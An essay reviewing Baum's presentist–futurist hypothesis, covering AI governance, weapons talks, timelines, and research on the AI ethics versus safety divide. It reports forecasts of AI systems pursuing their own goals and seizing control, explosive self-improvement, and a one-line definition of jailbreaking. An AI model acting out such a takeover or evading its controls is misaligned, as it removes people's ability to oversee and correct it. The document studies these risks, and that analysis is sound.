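Most of the 2020 paper applies the hypothesis to four areas of policy and society. Baum found the strongest support in governance institutions, because they last. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent members since 1945, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has operated since 1988. He hoped for something similar from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France were then proposing. Its early documents covered privacy, jobs and human rights, with no sign of interest in general AI, but Baum thought futurists could change this by taking part.

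The Partnership launched later that year with 15 founding members. In July 2024 it combined with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a much older intergovernmental body, with a joint membership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024). By 2026 it had 46 member countries and the European Union, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Ministers meeting in New Delhi that February welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia (GPAI, 2026). The priorities they listed included voluntary reporting, AI in agriculture, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but not human-level AI.

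Baum was right that the Partnership would last, though it survived by merging after four years. But the hypothesis also requires that futurists have a reason to care about the Partnership, and they do only if it affects long-term AI. Six years on, its agenda was still mostly presentist, so calling the support for the hypothesis "strong" was generous.

Baum found the evidence on collective action ambiguous. Collective action problems arise here when every AI project would be better off if all of them showed restraint, but each has a reason not to. Social scientists have found three broad kinds of solution. Governments can regulate, but Baum thought a global authority with the power to stop dangerous projects was very unlikely and that even a modest treaty might be unachievable. Private owners can restrict access to a resource, as the makers of advanced chips might, but most of the benefit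 would go to other people. Communities can also organise themselves, as in Baum's example of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group that had admitted its first Chinese member, Baidu, in 2018.

Baum's doubts about treaties have held up. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva on conventional weapons ended without starting negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States.

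The reactions may be more useful to Baum than the outcome. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which Baum had classed as futurist, called the agreement empty. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots objected that armies were already deploying the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. A futurist organisation and a campaign about present harm wanted the same treaty on the issue Baum had used as his worked example. This is one case, and van Rooijen's objection suggests that AI weapons were by then a near-term issue, but it comes closer to testing the empirical hypothesis than anything in Baum's paper.

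Self-organisation among AI companies looked no better than the treaty talks that month. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and that the American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the algorithm work, as quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His public appeal suggests that the companies had not already agreed to a pause.

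Baum's verdict on corporate development depended on whether research towards general AI would also make money in the short term, which he calls "AGI profit–R&D synergy". He didn't know whether it would. If it did, companies would have a financial reason to continue the research even against the public interest, and regulating them would be harder. In 2019 Parson, Re and colleagues could still describe leading AI firms as rich and secure enough to afford speculative research some distance from any product. Other profits pay for the research in that case.

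By late 2026 Anthropic was planning a stock market listing, which offered investors a more direct bet on advanced AI. Its listing document warned of existential risks to humanity, according to a Guardian article of September 29 that Wells (2026) links to in *Driverless*. A company that raises money this way expects work on very advanced AI to be profitable, and sells products based on that work in the meantime. This is close to what Baum had in mind, although a listing shows only that people expect profits, not that the research has earned any. Anthropic published the warning and went on raising money, which fits less well with another of his fears, that AI companies would spread doubt about the dangers, as tobacco companies did about cancer.

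Baum found some support in his last area, militaries. They plan decades ahead, they were already funding some research on general AI, and they dislike weapons that behave unexpectedly. He thought they could even urge caution, at least in peacetime. When an official at the US Office of Naval Research was asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons, he replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He had pointed out that the country opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and then changed its position at once.

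Militaries have stayed involved. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, finds them accelerating their investments worldwide. Long-term AI has also entered strategic debate in a way that Baum did not see in 2020. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that a great power close to building superintelligence could tempt its rivals into a preventive strike. Lonergan thinks such ideas contain a great deal of hype. Other scholars of military AI avoid them altogether. *Computer says, "war"?*, a 2026 article on AI and decisions to go to war, opens by setting aside "the singularity" for something it calls "more mundane".

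Presentists and futurists therefore both have reasons to study militaries, as Baum expected. But the two groups may want quite different things from militaries, and the opposition from the United States and Russia in Geneva gives little sign that militaries are urging caution, as he hoped they would.

### Whether a medium term remains

Baum warned that his three periods were relative to 2019 and 2020 and would shift. Six years later, the middle period may be very short. Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant, as Wells quotes him, that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk of this in the next year at about 10%. He also gave a one in three chance that superintelligence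 powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there was no slowdown. The second figure is higher because an AI could have that power without using it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That would leave up to 14 years, enough for a medium term worth planning for. But a median date for automation is not directly comparable to a risk of takeover, and Erdil and his opponent in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, are closer than the dates suggest. Erdil also gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

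Erdil traced the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI systems work on AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Each improvement makes them better at finding the next one, and the gains grow by many orders of magnitude before the loop stops, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence in this scenario. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

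Baum expected a short medium term to have more continuity than a long one. He did not foresee that a short one could be discontinuous, as it would be in a software-only singularity. Such a singularity would pack a decade of change into months, and earlier techniques or institutions might count for little afterwards. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also uses discontinuity as the dividing line, arguing that people should treat AI as a normal technology unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improving AI.

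If Erdil's median is right, there is still a medium term for Baum's hypothesis to apply to, and slow change would favour it. If Kokotajlo is right, human-level AI is nearly a near-term technology by Baum's own definition, because developers can see most of the path to it. Presentists and futurists would then share an interest in the next two or three years because the near term and long term had merged, rather than because they had found common ground in a medium term.

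Either way, the argument from distance has become much weaker, since even Erdil's median falls well inside Etzioni's 25-year horizon. Crawford's argument that existing harms should come first doesn't depend on timelines, so no forecast can refute it. Despite their different odds, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on some practical steps, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty on superintelligence may be necessary. Baum was looking for this kind of agreement, but both of them reached it out of concern about superintelligence.

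## Studies of the later split between AI ethics and AI safety

By 2023 the two camps had become known as AI ethics and AI safety. The AI ethics community centred on fairness, accountability and the present harms of deployed systems, while the AI safety community centred on keeping advanced AI reliable and under control, including to prevent catastrophe. Both had a much larger audience because OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

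In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a shorter statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors objected, much as Crawford had in 2016, that such talk let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation about risk and regulation.

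### New labels for the factions

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, first posted in December 2023, thought the press and social media were exaggerating the quarrel. They described a stereotype of each camp and argued that many people fit neither. They found that the camps disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect uncontrollable systems to become possible if progress continues, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values, since safety researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize the worst-off. But both camps distrust technology companies and support many of the same policies.

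AI ethics roughly matches Baum's presentists and AI safety his futurists, but the groups don't fully overlap. Ng, a leading example of a presentist, dismissed work on superintelligence as unproductive, but that doesn't make him an AI ethicist. Some of Baum's futurists were not necessarily safety researchers, since they wanted to build general AI because it was a grand goal. Much safety research, such as work on "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules), also concerns systems that people already use.

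Both new camps are societalist under Baum's other distinction, because both judge AI by its effects on people. The 2023 dispute was therefore largely within the faction he had hoped to build. He had expected societalists to bargain over their differences, but some doubted that they could.

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems on people's rights, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to one way of calculating them. They argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm confined to the present. Anyone who uses this method therefore can't treat a human rights violation today as comparably important.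 Müller and Spielkamp conclude that as long as such frameworks dominate, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

This is a fair objection to the futurists who come to AI through ethics, whom Baum described in similar terms. It is weaker against someone like Christiano, who fears a takeover within three years, because a takeover that soon would threaten people alive now, so his concern doesn't depend on counting future generations. The objection also doesn't rule out agreements like those Stix and Maas proposed, since a longtermist can support independent audits of AI systems without changing their view of how much present harms matter relative to future ones.

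### Who writes papers with whom

Bristow and colleagues suggested collecting evidence to settle the questions that evidence could settle. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected evidence on research collaboration. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, the keywords also matched about half of a sample of unrelated papers, so Roytburg and Miller used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers.

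Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then built a network that linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of the links joined members of the same camp, a measure that network researchers call homophily.

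That number is hard to interpret because the labels and the links come from the same papers. A joint paper's keywords count towards both co-authors' labels, so co-authors tend to end up in the same camp automatically. If the definitions are applied strictly, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would make at least one of them a mixed author. The remaining 16.9% of links would then have to involve mixed authors, and would not join the two pure camps directly.

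Their statistical tests don't remove the problem. In one, they shuffled the labels randomly among authors and found much lower homophily, but shuffling also breaks the link between an author's label and the papers it was based on. A better test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question. Researchers in the two camps may well avoid each other, but 83.1% is probably too high an estimate of how much.

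A further difficulty is that 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers were mixed authors, which is odd for two communities that supposedly keep apart. This doesn't prove that the two are on friendly terms, though, because one keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation".

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-camp pairs were connected (the match with the earlier percentage is a coincidence), compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This is better evidence of a gap, since longer chains depend less on any single shared paper. But the gap is small, and it is not quite the one the paper's title suggests, because ethics researchers were thinly connected to everyone, including one another. Only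 15.0% of pairs within AI ethics were connected within five steps, against 23.6% within AI safety. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp and same-camp pairs was no longer statistically significant.

Their most alarming claim is that contact between the camps depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. A few prolific authors hold the whole network together, so they would seem to connect almost any two groups marked out in it. Losing them would hurt contact within each camp as well as between the two.

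Roytburg and Miller measured only one kind of contact between researchers, co-authorship. They chose not to study citations, although researchers can read and use work by people they have never written a paper with. They also left out preprints, where much new safety research appears.

### What the two camps study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of the research. They sorted papers by source, which avoids the keyword problem. The ethics set contains all 1,770 papers in the proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier survey and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of them then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies.

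Ethics papers most often deal with discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions, while safety papers most often deal with badly specified or tested systems. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

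They also found considerable overlap. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their outputs, that benchmarks are unreliable, and that governance is inadequate. The two groups often want the same thing for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations so that somebody can be held responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. This fits Baum's view that technical research can serve both camps, though a tool built for one purpose may not suit the other. For example, a diagram of a model's internal circuits is little use to someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

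The two sets of papers have also grown more similar in language, mostly because the safety papers' language has become more like that of the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging, but caution that AI writing tools could be making all scientific prose more alike.

One person's reading of abstracts is a limited basis for comparing two fields, and some of the study's choices probably affected how much overlap it found. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out the "sociotechnical" approach to AI safety, which brings in social science and is an obvious place to look for common ground. Still, their results are compatible with those of Roytburg and Miller, because two groups can work on the same problems separately. If they do, a joint project is more promising than it would be if they had nothing in common.

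Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the split: attacking the other side, ignoring it, working politely in parallel, and "critical bridging", or working together on shared problems while stating openly where the sides disagree. They favour bridging, as Baum did. Unlike Baum in 2018, they ask what should happen when the two sides recommend incompatible measures, but they leave the question open.

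### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

*Nature*'s editors, like Crawford before them, relied on the distraction hypothesis that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this hypothesis in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

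Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

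The frightening headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the increase in the third experiment was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

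One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier result was probably mostly noise.

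In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Strangely, they rated the two kinds of harm as having roughly equal impact if they happened. People who took human extinction literally would surely rate its impact above that of biased software, so some participants may not have been picturing extinction.

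The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which members of the public who read about killer machines stop caring about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, since each participant saw five headlines once. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas newspapers and foundations have to divide limited space and money among risks. Crawford's complaint in 2016 was largely about money and conferences, and it could be right even if no reader's opinions changed.

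### What moves people to act

People may worry about a risk without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, 15 times, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

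Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was weakest or second-weakest in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are not many to represent a theme. A single line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the whole mental health score, and better writing might have helped existential risk too. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought warnings of extinction to a very large audience. Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, since they work for advocacy and campaign organisations (the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State) and present the test as validation of a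 strategy they also argue for on other grounds. Their views make the result more credible in one respect, because they believe in existential risk and would presumably have liked the public to respond to it.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a strategy very close to Baum's. He advised starting with near-term issues when talking to AI researchers, and they advise doing the same with the public. Both hope that the long-term cause will benefit later. Baum relied on lasting norms and widening concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues rely on institutions. For instance, anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections, which would also be useful against a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda.

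They admit that it could fail. Lawmakers might respond with age limits for chatbots and stop there. Baum's version has the same weakness, but here it is easier to check, because anyone can read a law and see whether it covers dangerous systems in general.

The ranking should also concern AI ethics researchers, because inequality was among the three weaker themes, along with mental health and existential risk. Discrimination was on Baum's list of near-term issues and may be a good choice for an audience of computer scientists, but the public in this test cared more about work and children. A popular campaign would have to move away from the favourite subjects of both camps.

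### Money and lawmakers

The studies of researchers and the studies of the public do not contradict each other. Roytburg and Miller looked at who works together, while the two opinion studies looked at what ordinary people worry about or might act on. A voter can fear both unemployment and extinction even if the specialists in each do not work together. None of these studies measured how funders divide their money or how lawmakers divide their time, the areas where one camp is most likely to gain at the other's expense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the division as a struggle over scarce resources, but say that funding lies outside their analysis.

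The available evidence on this point comes from people who favour one side. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellow whom the same funder's programme placed in 2022 in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that the safety camp had money and access, but not that ethics research would otherwise have received either. A philanthropist who gives to prevent extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead. According to Bristow and colleagues, some on the safety side dispute that there is any imbalance. Researchers could study the question further by tracing grants to both fields over time, or by counting the hours that legislative committees spend on each.

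### What became of Baum's proposals

Baum's papers had a modest readership. In May 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications that counts citations between them, listed 61 citations of the 2017 paper on promoting beneficial AI and 28 of the 2018 paper on reconciling the factions. Later writers mostly took up his arguments about how developers react to rules.

Baum's vocabulary did not catch on, and researchers who study the division now write about ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller do not cite Baum, although they document the kind of split he wanted to heal, and he is not among the references that Bristow and colleagues name. His terms may have failed to spread partly because people use "ethics" and "safety" to name their own work. "Presentist" sounds like an accusation of short-sightedness, and few computer scientists would call themselves intellectualists. An unattractive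 name was a handicap for the societalist faction, which needed people to identify with it.

Baum has continued to discuss both near-term and long-term AI. In April 2025 he gave a two-part interview to the podcast AI and You, whose topics included near-term and long-term value and the use of AI to sway blocs of voters. The second part, AI and You's *254* (2025), ranged from national bias in today's models to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a very advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. On his website in July 2026, Baum (2026) listed "runaway AI" with climate change and nuclear war among the extreme catastrophes he has spent his career studying. He wrote that the United States faces two kinds of threat, extreme catastrophes and the loss of democracy, and that the 2024 election and the Trump administration had made him fear both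 were growing.
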